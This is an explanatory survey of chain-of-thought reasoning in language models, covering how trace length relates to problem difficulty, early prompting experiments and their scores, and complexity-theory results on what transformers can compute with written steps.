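# Chain-of-thought reasoning: how the length of a reasoning trace relates to the difficulty of the problem

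## Reasoning traces, their length, and ways to measure difficulty

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, where a token is roughly a short word or part of one. Such models often answer hard questions more accurately when they first write out intermediate steps. These steps form a chain of thought, which the model can use as input while it generates the rest of its response. The reasoning trace is all the text between the question and the final answer, and it can run from a few dozen tokens to tens of thousands. Whether harder problems take longer traces, as one would expect, depends on how length and difficulty are defined, because researchers use both words for several different quantities.

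### One token at a time

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. A forward pass runs through the stack once, from the first layer to the last, and produces one new token. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) gives figures for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers and about 1.72 billion weights (the numbers set by training). Each pass multiplies every weight once. Every layer also uses attention, which combines information from the tokens so far. With 16,000 tokens of earlier text, attention adds another 1.88 billion multiplications to each pass.

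A longer question therefore requires more computation in each pass, but the pass still has 28 layers, and each layer can use only what the one below it has finished. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe more input as making the computation wider but not deeper. The only way to get more depth is to write a token and feed it back in, so a model that writes a thousand tokens makes a thousand passes in sequence.

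Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, use the example of 1+2+3+4+5+6+7, which contains six additions. A model could write 28 straight away, but it would have to do all six additions in a single pass. It could instead start by writing "1+2=3". The 3 then becomes part of the input, so it is available to the first layer in the next pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that this is the only way a result from a late layer of a transformer can reach an early one. The model continues with "3+3=6", then "6+4=10", and reaches 28 after six steps of one addition each. It could also take two steps of three additions each, "1+2+3+4=10" and then "10+5+6+7=28". This trace is shorter, but the pass that writes 10 has to do three additions.

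### Prompted and trained chains of thought

A prompt can get a model to produce a chain of thought, either by including an instruction such as "think step by step" or by showing a worked solution for the model to imitate. Prompts of this kind were already raising scores on arithmetic word problems in 2022, with no change to the model's weights.

A reasoning model writes a trace without being instructed to, because its developers have trained it to. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn a reward more likely. The reward often depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and is then called an outcome reward. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early reasoning models. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reports that a reasoning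 model uses about as many of its layers as the model it was built from, and that its gains come from longer text rather than from deeper computation per token. If so, the trained trace helps in the same way as the written-out sum.

In practice, trained reasoning and prompted step-by-step reasoning can still behave quite differently. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that lets users switch off its trained reasoning. One task was to decide whether a string of digits held more ones than zeros. The model was almost always right with trained reasoning on. When trained reasoning was off and the prompt told the model to count step by step, it often skipped the steps and gave a wrong total.

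### Steps and tokens

Some researchers measure the length of a trace in steps and others in tokens. Wu and colleagues count steps. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) also count steps in *Thinking Past the Answer*, splitting each trace at its line breaks. They argue that a count of steps depends less on formatting and wordiness than a count of tokens does. Prices and limits, however, are set in tokens.

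Even for the sum, the number of tokens is not proportional to the number of steps. Suppose that every number and every sign is one token. A step with *t* additions then contains *t*+1 numbers, *t* plus signs, an equals sign and a result, which makes 2*t*+3 tokens. A trace that covers *T* additions in *N* steps therefore has 2*T*+3*N* tokens. The six-step version has 30 tokens and the two-step version has 18, so the longer trace has three times as many steps but only about 1.7 times as many tokens.

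The layout of a trace also affects its length. In the format that Wu and colleagues use, the model copies out the rest of the sum after each step ("Remaining: 3+3+4+5+6+7"). For a sum with *T* additions, done one per step, this copying lengthens the trace from 5*T* tokens to *T*²+5*T*−1. Going from six additions to twelve doubles the number of steps but more than triples the number of tokens, from 65 to 203. The length of these traces therefore grows linearly when measured in steps and quadratically when measured in tokens.

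### Four lengths

In an invented example, a small model gets a step of three additions right 95% of the time and a step of one addition right 99.9% of the time, and it usually fails if it has to produce the whole sum in one pass. Two steps of three additions succeed with probability 0.95², about 90%, and six steps of one addition with probability 0.999⁶, about 99.4%. If these are the only two layouts, and "reliably" means at least 90% of the time, the four lengths are as follows.

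| Length | Definition | For the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | The fewest trace tokens with which a given kind of model can reliably solve the problem | 18 |
| Optimal length | The trace length at which a given model's accuracy is highest | 30 |
| Produced length | The number of trace tokens the model in fact writes | 600, say, if it checks its work over and over |
| Token budget | The largest number of trace tokens the model may write | 1,024, say |

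Reasoning models can write long traces even for very easy problems. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, reproduces a 619-token reply from DeepSeek-R1 to the question "What is 1 plus 2?" The reply includes counting on fingers and a number line, while a direct answer takes 17 tokens by the survey's count. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across 14 basic tasks, such as summing lists. Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens and got 79% right, while its reasoning version averaged 6,066 tokens and got 72% right.

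Models also differ greatly in the length of the traces they produce. *TuringSpace* (2026) reports that on one set of visual puzzles, GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, used 319 tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015. Both models attempted the same puzzles, so a difference this large must come from the models.

The longer layout is more accurate in the invented case, but this isn't always true. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on sums written out in steps of various sizes. On sums with 24 additions, one network reached 96% accuracy with five steps, its best result, but only 68% when it did one addition per step.

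Minimum length is the hardest of the four to pin down, since nobody can observe it directly. Tomlinson and colleagues define it for a whole family of problems. Take every procedure that solves all inputs of size *n*, find the longest trace each one needs on any of those inputs, and keep the smallest of these worst cases:

*c*(*n*) = min over procedures of ( max over inputs of size *n* of the tokens written )

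Results about this can be proved, but only for an idealised model. Caldarella and colleagues instead take a measurement for one real model on one question. They cut a finished trace after each step, force the model to answer immediately, and record the earliest cut at which the answer is right. They call the result "optimal length", but it is closer to a minimum as the table uses the term. It may also be too short for a reliable solution, because a single correct answer at an early cut may be luck.

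A token budget can be hard or soft. Tomlinson and colleagues could give Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a limit anywhere from 128 to 32,768 tokens. GPT-5.2 offered only effort levels (none, low, medium and high), which shift how much the model tends to write without setting a number of tokens. Under a hard limit, a model that writes long traces can run out of tokens before it reaches the answer. When Srivastava and colleagues held reasoning models to 1,024 tokens, accuracy fell from 72% to 44%. This drop doesn't show that basic arithmetic needs more than 1,024 tokens, since Phi-4 did better on the same tasks with well under half that.

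### Five measures of difficulty

The simplest measure of difficulty is input size, the number of tokens or items in the problem. Theorists like it because it is easy to count and vary. But a large input isn't necessarily a hard one. Tomlinson and colleagues found that models could pick the largest number from a list almost perfectly without a reasoning trace, and that with reasoning turned on, they wrote no more for long lists than for short ones.

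Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done in order because each needs the result of the last. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with Sudoku. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but many blanks in the easy ones can be filled independently, so extra processors speed up the work. In the hard one, each blank depends on another being filled first. Serial depth is a property of the problem, and a particular written solution may be much more serial than necessary. For example, adding 1 through 7 from left to right takes six additions in a row. But 1+2, 3+4 and 5+6 can be done at the same time, then 3+7 and 11+7, then 10+18, so the serial depth is three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a tree of this kind adds *n* numbers in about log₂ *n* rounds.

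Other problems, unlike sums, are hard because there are many possibilities to rule out, so their difficulty can be measured by the size of the search. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) studies logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. A puzzle with *N* houses and *M* attributes has (*N*!)^*M* candidate solutions. That is 1,296 for three houses and four attributes, and about 25 billion for five and five, although the puzzle still fits on a page. This count can overstate the difficulty, because good clues may eliminate nearly all the candidates at once. The paper therefore also counts how often a standard constraint solver hits a contradiction and has to back up. If the solver hits none, the puzzle can usually be solved by plain forward deduction, however many candidates it has.

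Human difficulty is how long people take or how often they get the problem wrong. Solving time needs some care. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), longer items took people longer (a correlation of 0.67), so the analysis removes the effect of item length before comparing people's times with models' token counts. Error rates have a different complication, which is that they depend on who sat the test. Test designers deal with it through item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people together. In its simplest version, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

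*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−β))

so that someone whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, use scores of this type for about 4,000 competition problems, based on the results of secondary-school students.

The last measure of difficulty is the model's own failure rate, which is one minus its pass rate, the share of its sampled attempts that are correct. Wu and colleagues estimate it by sampling 60 solutions per question. It is the obvious choice for predicting what a given model will get wrong, but it depends on how long the trace is allowed to be. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on several sets of mathematics problems and took the majority answer of five attempts. It got 86.6% right at low effort and 92.0% at high effort, so the same problems were easier at high effort by this measure.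 Anyone who relates trace length to failure rate therefore has to say at which effort setting they measured the failures.

These measures seem to agree only weakly. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied item response theory to the results of thousands of language models, treating the models as test-takers. The resulting difficulty had a correlation of 0.49 with the number of solution steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Question length is another popular proxy for difficulty, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) includes it among its measures. On the competition problems of Lugoloobi and colleagues, question length had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with human difficulty.

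A problem that Tomlinson and colleagues analyse shows why input size and serial depth must sometimes conflict as measures of difficulty. The input is a list in which each entry gives a position in the list, and the task is to start at position 1 and follow the links a set number of times. If the list is 4, 7, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5 and the task asks for three links, position 1 holds 4, position 4 holds 6, and position 6 holds 3, so the answer is 3. If the list had a thousand entries, three look-ups would still be enough, and a trace would only have to record three positions. The problem would be far harder as measured by input size, but its serial depth would be unchanged. Asking for six links in the original seven-entry list leaves the input almost unchanged but doubles the number of positions to record.

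With four lengths and five measures of difficulty, the claim that harder problems take more reasoning could mean twenty different things, and some may be true while others are false. For example, *Performative Thinking?* (2025) reports that on mazes the produced length followed the complexity of the problem only when the mazes resembled those in the training data. This result is not evidence either way about the minimum length. The rate of growth also matters. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the minimum length for comparing ones and zeros in their idealised model grows at least in proportion to the input, while Lin and colleagues suggest that the number of tokens required for logic puzzles may grow exponentially.

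## Chain-of-thought prompting and what it gained

In 2021 and 2022, several research groups, most with members at Google, found that language models solved far more arithmetic problems when they wrote out their working before the answer. A few follow-up experiments also varied the amount of working, providing early evidence on how the length of a trace affects accuracy.

### A worked prompt

A chain-of-thought prompt consists of solved problems with their working, followed by the question that the user wants answered. This invented one has a single solved problem:

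> A shelf holds 40 books. Readers borrow 15 of them, and a librarian then adds 3 boxes of 4 books each. How many books does the shelf hold now? After readers borrow 15 books, the shelf holds 40 − 15 = 25. Three boxes of 4 books make 3 × 4 = 12 books. 25 + 12 = 37. The answer is 37.
>
> A farmer has 50 eggs. She breaks 8 of them and packs the rest into boxes of 6. How many boxes does she fill?

A language model tends to continue the pattern of the text it is given, so it will probably work through the egg problem in the same way: 50 − 8 = 42, then 42 ÷ 6 = 7, so the answer is 7. The usual prompt at the time also contained solved problems, but without the working. The question about the shelf was followed directly by "The answer is 37", and the model then answered the second question with only a number, which it had to find without writing down any steps.

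Researchers call both kinds of prompt few-shot because they include a few examples. A zero-shot prompt includes none, so its chain-of-thought version is just the question about the eggs followed by "Let's think step by step."

### The first scores

In *Show Your Work* (2021), which preceded chain-of-thought prompting, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on one task) to write intermediate steps in what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad used the school method, in which 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. The training sums had numbers of up to eight digits. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, larger scratchpad models did better than smaller ones, while models trained on sums and answers without the steps failed completely.

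Results on computer programs were more mixed. The task was to predict the output of a short Python program, and the scratchpad listed each line as it ran, with the value of every variable. After training on 374 programming problems, the scratchpad model solved 5% of the test tasks, while a model that answered directly solved 10%. When Nye and colleagues added about 17,000 programs that a language model had written, the scratchpad model rose to 17% and the direct model fell to 5%. The steps seem to have helped little until the model had seen enough examples to write them correctly.

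Training with a scratchpad also gives a model more information, and this alone might have made it better at addition. To test this, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and retrained them to answer directly. They found no significant benefit from the earlier scratchpad training, so the extra information doesn't seem to explain the gain.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that very large models needed no extra training. They wrote eight solved word problems by hand and put them before each test question. The table gives some of their scores for Google's PaLM (540 billion weights) and LaMDA (137 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion).

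| Test | Model | Examples without working | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | PaLM | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| MultiArith (several operations) | PaLM | 42.2% | 94.7% |
| MultiArith | LaMDA | 7.6% | 44.9% |
| SingleOp (one operation) | PaLM | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| SingleOp | LaMDA | 73.2% | 76.2% |

PaLM scored 56.9% on GSM8K, slightly above the previous record of 55%, set by a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model checking its solutions.

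The gains were largest on problems with several steps. PaLM had little room to improve on one-operation problems. LaMDA had more room but gained only 3 points on them, compared with 37 on MultiArith. One would expect this if a model can easily do a single operation in one forward pass but can't do a series of them.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. On MultiArith, adding "Let's think step by step" to each question raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples did better, with 93.0% and 48.7%, but the one sentence produced most of the gain. Its wording mattered a good deal. Of the sixteen phrases they tried on MultiArith, "Let's think" reached 57.5% and "Abrakadabra!" reached 15.5%.

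Some of their other gains are less solid because they depend on the wording of a second prompt. Once the model has written its reasoning, the researchers add a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" for the model to complete. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions about general knowledge, accuracy with one wording of this prompt rose from 12.7% without the reasoning to 54.8% with it. With another wording, it fell from 54.3% to 52.3%. Guessing would get about half the questions right, so the 12.7% score suggests that most replies were not a usable yes or no.

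Kojima and colleagues also read through the model's mistakes on MultiArith. Even these short traces were sometimes too long, because the model reached the right answer, then continued with unnecessary steps and ended up with a wrong one.

### Why small models gained nothing

Chain-of-thought examples did not help smaller models and sometimes lowered their scores. On GSM8K, Wei and colleagues found that adding reasoning steps to the examples in the prompt lowered the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 4.9% to 4.1%, and a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's from 4.0% to 2.4%. They put the threshold for a benefit at around 100 billion parameters, although in their tests the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score, from 9.6% to 29.9%.

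Small models wrote fluent chains that made no sense, contained arithmetic errors, or repeated themselves and never reached an answer. Wei and colleagues classified 45 errors made by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and found that 20 were misunderstandings of the question and 18 left out a step. The largest PaLM got many of these problems right. A chain also gives a weak model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it gets all the steps in a four-step chain right only 24% of the time.

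*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the model size needed for chain-of-thought reasoning is shrinking as developers fine-tune models to write chains of thought.

### What the controls rule out

A worked solution states the calculation, adds tokens and therefore computation, and may help the model recall relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested each of these effects with a separate variant of the prompt. The scores below are for LaMDA. MAWPS is a collection of mostly easier word problems that includes SingleOp and MultiArith.

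| What the examples contain | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% |
| Worked steps, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then worked steps | 6.1% | 43.6% |

Writing only the equation produced about half of the gain on MAWPS, where the equation can often be read straight off the question. On GSM8K it produced no gain. In one GSM8K problem, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points, and then miscalculated the result. When it worked in sentences, it first found 5 points for the second period and then 9 in total. So the steps on GSM8K must help by doing more than supplying the final equation.

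The dots were used to test whether extra tokens help regardless of their content. The dots did not help these models ("Reasoning that is not written down" covers newer models and filler text). This control is weaker than it looks, because there were only as many dots as characters in the equation, and a worked solution is usually much longer than its equation. But dots also cannot carry an interim result into the next pass, as "3+3=6" did in the sum from 1 to 7.

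In the last variant, the model writes its answer first and explains it afterwards. This did no better than leaving the steps out, which suggests that the worked examples do more than call up the right knowledge, since that should help about as much in either order. The difference was larger when the task was to join the last letters of a person's first and last names, where LaMDA got 77.5% right with the steps first and none with the steps last.

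Chains of thought that led to correct answers were usually sound. Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K solutions in which LaMDA had found the correct answer, and the reasoning was valid in all but one or two.

### Voting and smaller steps

All of these scores come from one trace per question, with the model choosing the most likely token at each step. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead have the model choose randomly among likely tokens, so that repeated attempts produce different reasoning traces. They then keep the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

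Suppose five attempts at the bookshelf problem give 37, 13, 37, 28 and 29. The 13 comes from subtracting the new books, the 28 from adding 3 books instead of 3 boxes, and the 29 from adding only one box. Only two of the five attempts are right, but the three mistakes lead to different numbers, so 37 wins the vote. Voting fails when one mistake is more common than the right answer. If most attempts added 3 books instead of 3 boxes, 28 would win, and more attempts would make this outcome more certain.

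Taking the most common answer from 40 attempts per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. A model with 20 billion weights improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole attempt, adjusted for length, but this scored 74.1%, no better than a plain count.

Voting multiplies the number of tokens by forty, but the extra tokens add no serial depth because no trace gets longer and the attempts can run in parallel. Voting corrects occasional slips, but it can't help with a problem that needs more steps than any of the attempts contains.

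Least-to-most prompting makes the sequence of steps longer. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) have the model split a problem into simpler ones, then solve these in order, with the earlier answers in the prompt. One test was to join the last letters of a list of words. For "think, machine, learning", an ordinary chain of thought finds k, e and g and joins all three at the end. The least-to-most version starts from the answer for the first two words, "ke", and adds the g.

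The examples in both prompts had two and three words. On lists of four words, the ordinary chain was right 84% of the time and least-to-most 94%. On twelve words, accuracy fell to 32% and 74%. If every word carried the same independent risk of error, tripling the length of the list would cube the accuracy, giving 60% and 83%. Both methods did worse than that, especially the ordinary chain, probably because its last step has to join all the letters at once and so grows with the list, whereas each least-to-most step adds a single letter. Even with eight examples, the ordinary chain reached only 38% on twelve words.

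The gap was even larger on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. A version of GPT-3 specialised in code got 16% right with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting.

### Longer examples

Zhou and colleagues changed both the size and the number of steps. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested the number more directly in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*. For their GSM8K examples, they used the eight training problems whose solutions had the most steps, counting each line as a step. These solutions averaged 9 steps, against 3.4 in the handwritten examples of Wei and colleagues. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 55.4%, and that of Codex, a related model for code, rose from 61.0% to 66.6%. The models also wrote more steps in their answers.

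Their biggest gain, 18 points for Codex on the MathQA dataset, came mostly from using examples from MathQA itself. The handwritten examples came from outside the dataset, and switching to random MathQA examples accounted for 11 of the 18 points.

Long solutions also come with other differences. They belong to harder problems, and they make the whole prompt longer. Fu and colleagues ran several checks on 200 GSM8K questions:

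- Eight examples of nine steps gave 58.5%, while 24 examples of three steps, with the same 72 steps in total, gave 51%.
- The eight examples with the longest text gave 57%, although they had fewer steps (59). The difference from 58.5% amounts to three questions.
- Eight examples with 72 steps but only half as many characters per step gave 51%.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the number of steps per example matters most, provided that the steps are of moderate length. But on GSM8K, halving the text in each step lowered accuracy as much as cutting the steps from nine to three, so the effect of step count is hard to separate from that of text length. MathQA gives better evidence that the number of steps matters more, since prompting with the longest examples gave much lower accuracy than prompting with those that had the most steps (31% against 42.5%).

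None of these checks distinguishes solution length from problem difficulty. It is also unclear which test questions benefited. According to the main text, the gain was clearest on questions with few steps, but according to a figure caption, the short examples did better on the easy GSM8K questions.

Fu and colleagues held the problem constant by sampling 50 attempts at each question and taking a vote among only some of them. The vote was most accurate when it excluded the attempts with the fewest steps, usually the bottom 10 to 20, and always worse when it included only the shortest. Excluding the shortest attempts improved on a vote among all 50 by only about one point for GPT-3 on GSM8K and 0.3 for Codex. The gain may simply come from removing short attempts that had skipped a necessary step.

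Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of length by keeping the same example problems and lengthening their solutions. With GPT-3.5, longer versions of automatically generated examples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 65.8% to 78.8%. Without any examples, adding "you must think more steps" to the usual instruction raised it from 64.1% to 76.1%. When they shortened the solutions by merging neighbouring sentences, most of the benefit of the examples disappeared.

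The added steps include setting up an equation, summarising the state of the problem and checking the answer. These help solve the problem as well as lengthen the reasoning, although the paper describes them as containing no new information. It also reports the best number of steps for each dataset, which favours the longer prompts. Even so, accuracy fell in some cases, for example from 92.1% to 89.0% on a set of simple one-equation problems when the prompts used handwritten examples.

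Jin and colleagues also argue that the length of a chain matters more than its correctness, because a mistake in the examples did little harm to arithmetic performance. But in the example they print, the faulty line "10 + 8 = 48" comes just before a sentence with the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48. A model could easily pick up the right method from that example.

Wei and colleagues had already tested a terser version of their own eight examples. With it, LaMDA's accuracy fell from 14.3% to 11.1% on GSM8K but rose by one to two points on three easier sets of word problems. This pattern is consistent with harder problems having a greater optimal length, but it comes from only one rewrite tested on one model. All of these experiments controlled the length of the examples, which affects the length of the model's own trace only indirectly. They compare solutions of a few lines with solutions of about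 ten, so they provide little evidence about traces that run to thousands of tokens.

### What the prompt is worth now

The early papers concentrated on arithmetic and puzzles, where the technique works best. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) gathered results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompts gave large gains on mathematics and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, accuracy was almost the same with and without the prompt, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

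According to *To CoT or not to CoT?*, much of the gain comes from carrying out formal steps more accurately, and a symbolic solver (a program that manipulates formulas by fixed rules) does this better still. Similarly, when Wei and colleagues passed the equations in LaMDA's chains of thought to a calculator in 2022, the model's score on MAWPS rose from 57.9% to 69.3%. On one set of commonsense questions, chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-3's score from 79.5% to 73.5%.

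Chain-of-thought prompts add less to reasoning models, which write a trace anyway. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared answers with and without such a prompt. With it, reasoning models improved very little and took 20% to 80% longer. Other models improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. The gain was larger for models that don't work step by step by default, which suggests that many models had by then learned to do so without being prompted. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

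The instruction doesn't reliably stand in for trained reasoning either, as the counting test by Tomlinson and colleagues showed.

*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites work in which chain-of-thought prompts made reasoning models significantly worse at tasks from cognitive psychology. The guide still recommends telling such models to "think hard", because some of them set their own effort and can set it too low. In the guide's example, ChatGPT-5 was asked to count the references in a document and gave a wrong number in under five seconds. In a new conversation, it took about 400 seconds and got the count right. Two conversations prove little, but here the phrase influences the length of a trace that the model would write anyway.

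The opposite instruction can also work. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a prompt that makes a reasoning model skip its long trace and give only the solution. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of the model's several attempts was right. As the number of attempts grew, skipping the trace matched or beat writing it out, with far fewer tokens. This scoring suits problems where a program can check each answer, but for other problems someone still has to work out which attempt is right.

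## How many written steps a problem requires

A problem requires a trace only if a single forward pass can't solve it, so the minimum length depends on how much one pass can do. Theorists use simplified transformers to study how the number of trace tokens must grow with the length of the input, *n*. The answer depends heavily on the simplifying assumptions. To decide whether a string contains an even number of ones, a transformer needs a trace about as long as the string under one set of assumptions and no trace under another.

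### What one forward pass can do

In complexity theory, a circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate can take any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow polynomially with the input length *n*, for example as *n*³, but the depth must stay the same for all input lengths.

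A transformer fits this description, because a longer input makes it wider but not deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from an earlier proof that a transformer without a trace can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the network's internal numbers have about log *n* bits, enough to count *n* input tokens. A few extra passes don't remove this limit because, as He et al. point out, running a transformer any fixed number of times still amounts to a circuit of fixed depth.

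TC⁰ circuits can add and multiply long numbers. They can also find the median of a list by counting, for every number at once, how many others are smaller, and then picking the number in the middle.

They probably can't track something that keeps changing. Suppose five cups stand in a row and the input lists *n* shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. A circuit could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, like the tree of additions for the sum from 1 to 7. But the depth of this tree is about log₂ *n*, which still grows with *n*, and complexity theorists widely conjecture that no circuit of fixed depth can work out the final order of the cups.

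Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task. Without written steps, the networks mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. Networks that wrote the arrangement after every shuffle solved the task. The written arrangements also gave those networks more to learn from, so the researchers trained others to predict the same arrangements without being able to read them back. These networks did not solve the task, which suggests that the benefit came from reading the steps back.

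He and colleagues measured how many rearrangements a network can track in a single pass, using a version of the problem with 60 possible arrangements instead of 120. Networks with two layers tracked about the first 8 rearrangements, however long the input was. Networks with four layers tracked about 30, and those with eight tracked about 110. Adding layers therefore lets a network track more rearrangements, but a long enough input will always exceed its limit.

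The conjecture behind these results is that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class of problems that circuits can solve if their depth may grow with log *n*. If the two classes were equal, a transformer could in principle track the cups in one pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a theorem by Chen and colleagues that needs no such conjecture. It concerns function composition, in which the output of each function is the input to the next. A transformer with *L* layers can't compose *L* functions in one pass if

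*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

where *H* is the number of attention heads (the units that do the attending in each layer), *d* is the dimension of each head and *p* is the number of bits per value. The right-hand side grows extremely slowly. For a single layer it is only the sixteenth root of *n*. With 16 heads of dimension 64 and 16-bit values, the left-hand side is 16,384, so the theorem would apply only to inputs of about 10⁶⁷ tokens or more. It proves that a limit exists but puts no limit on any real prompt.

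### What longer traces add

Merrill and Sabharwal, and Li and colleagues, worked out which problems a transformer can solve if the number of written steps is allowed to grow with the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | When this is a real gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more | |
| About *n* | All regular languages, among other problems | If TC⁰ differs from NC¹ |
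| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) | If TC⁰ differs from P |

Li and colleagues argue for the second row by noting that a short trace can take only a few forms. If *n* is 1,000, then log₂ *n* is about 10, and a trace of ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 has 1,024 possible versions. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the transformer would have written at that point, and take its answer from the version that passes. This adds only a fixed amount of depth, so the problem was already in TC⁰ without the trace. The circuit becomes about a thousand times larger. The theory allows this growth, but a real network has a fixed number of weights, so a short trace could well help in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a looser limit for logarithmic traces and report knowing of no concrete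 reasoning problem where so few steps would help.

A regular language is a yes/no problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading the input once. One example is whether the five cups end up where they started, since the machine only has to store which of 120 arrangements they are in. The trace records the arrangement after every shuffle, so it has *n* entries for *n* shuffles.

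With polynomially many steps, a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. It can therefore solve any problem in P. It can't solve problems outside P, because an ordinary computer can carry out each forward pass in polynomial time, and polynomially many passes still take polynomial time.

Li and colleagues use a different construction, in which each token gives the output of one gate in a circuit. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs, and the network computes the output from them. A circuit with *T* gates therefore takes *T* tokens, however deep it is. This network stores the circuit's wiring in its position embeddings (the numbers that encode each token's position), so every input length needs a different network. Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all lengths but have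 to change the standard architecture slightly.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. He and colleagues trained networks to write down only every second arrangement, every fourth, and so on. These networks did no better than guessing, and only networks that wrote every arrangement solved the task. The theory doesn't predict this, because a trace of *n*/2 entries also grows with the input, and networks of the same depth had tracked about 30 rearrangements in one pass when they had a training signal at every position. The shorter traces must have failed because training didn't find the weights.

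A newer theorem covers step counts between those in the table. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove that letting the trace grow even slightly faster makes strictly more problems solvable. For example, some problems are solvable with about *n*^1.01 steps but not with about *n*. The result holds for all reasonable step counts that grow at least as fast as *n* and doesn't depend on any conjecture.

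The proof begins with a cruder comparison. A Turing machine needs about *t*³ steps to imitate a transformer that writes *t* tokens, and a transformer can imitate a Turing machine at one token per step. If *t*⁹ tokens were no more useful than *t*, Turing machines could do in *t*³ steps everything they can do in *t*⁹, which contradicts a theorem from 1965. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues add dummy symbols to the input, so that the same number of tokens is smaller relative to the input's length. They show that if *n*^1.01 tokens were no better than *n*, then *n*^1.02 would be no better than *n*^1.01, and so on up to *n*⁹. That would make *n*⁹ tokens no better than *n*, which the cruder comparison already rules out.

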